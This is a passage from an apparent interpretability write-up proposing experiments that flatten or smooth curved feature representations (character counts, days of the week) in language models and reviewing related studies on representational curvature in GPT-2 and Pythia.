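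Flattening the curve moves its ends much farther apart. In the earlier example of 150 character counts spaced R/10 apart within a distance R of the centre, the ends of the straight line lie about 7.5R from the centre. Shrinking the line to fit within R would make the spacing between neighbours 7.5 times smaller, so they would be harder to distinguish under the same noise. A thorough experiment would test both the full-length and the shrunken line, since the capacity account predicts this conflict between length and spacing. It should also measure the curve after the model's normalisation, which can bend a straight line again.

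Flattening will probably damage performance whether or not the bend is useful, because the later layers learned to read the original points. Two additions would help to interpret the damage:

- Move the points by the same average distance without changing the shape of the curve, for example by rotating it into other directions. If this does as much harm as flattening, the model is reacting to unfamiliar activations in general.
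- Keep the flattened points and retrain only the layers that read them. If performance recovers, the computation didn't need the bend, even though the original weights relied on it.

The second addition predicts that if the count and the line width both lie on straight lines, the attention score of a boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku will have no peak near the end of a line of text. Retraining a single head's matrices would not restore the peak, though several heads and an MLP together might learn another solution.

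Days of the week need a different version of the test, because straightening a loop separates Sunday from Monday. The researcher can instead remove the ripples to leave a plain circle, enlarged so that neighbouring days stay the same distance apart. For the loop with amplitudes 1, ½ and ⅓, this lowers the normalised curvature from 1.46 to 1, the minimum for a closed curve. If the ripples cause the jumps under linear steering, a straight path from Monday to Thursday on the new circle should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

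### Experiments that come close

No one appears to have published this control for a feature manifold in a language model. The helix study compared curves with different functions, but even its simplest polynomial had three terms, so the comparison didn't include a straight line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* compared a straight line with a helix for character counts, but it retrained the early layers to produce each shape, so other changes in those layers could account for some of the difference.

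Manson leaves open whether the curvature of processing paths has a causal role. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini tested this directly in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* by making small changes to single activations in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. Each change was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. Changes that bent the path more also made the next prediction less certain, but only when they lay in directions along which the text's own path had been moving. Changes in random directions or along the main principal components of the activations had no reliable effect.

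They also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty or a reward for bending in the path from word to word in layers 7 and 8. The straighter models made slightly more confident predictions, with a similar validation loss. This experiment does change the geometry during training, but a model could satisfy the penalty without straightening the curve for any particular concept.
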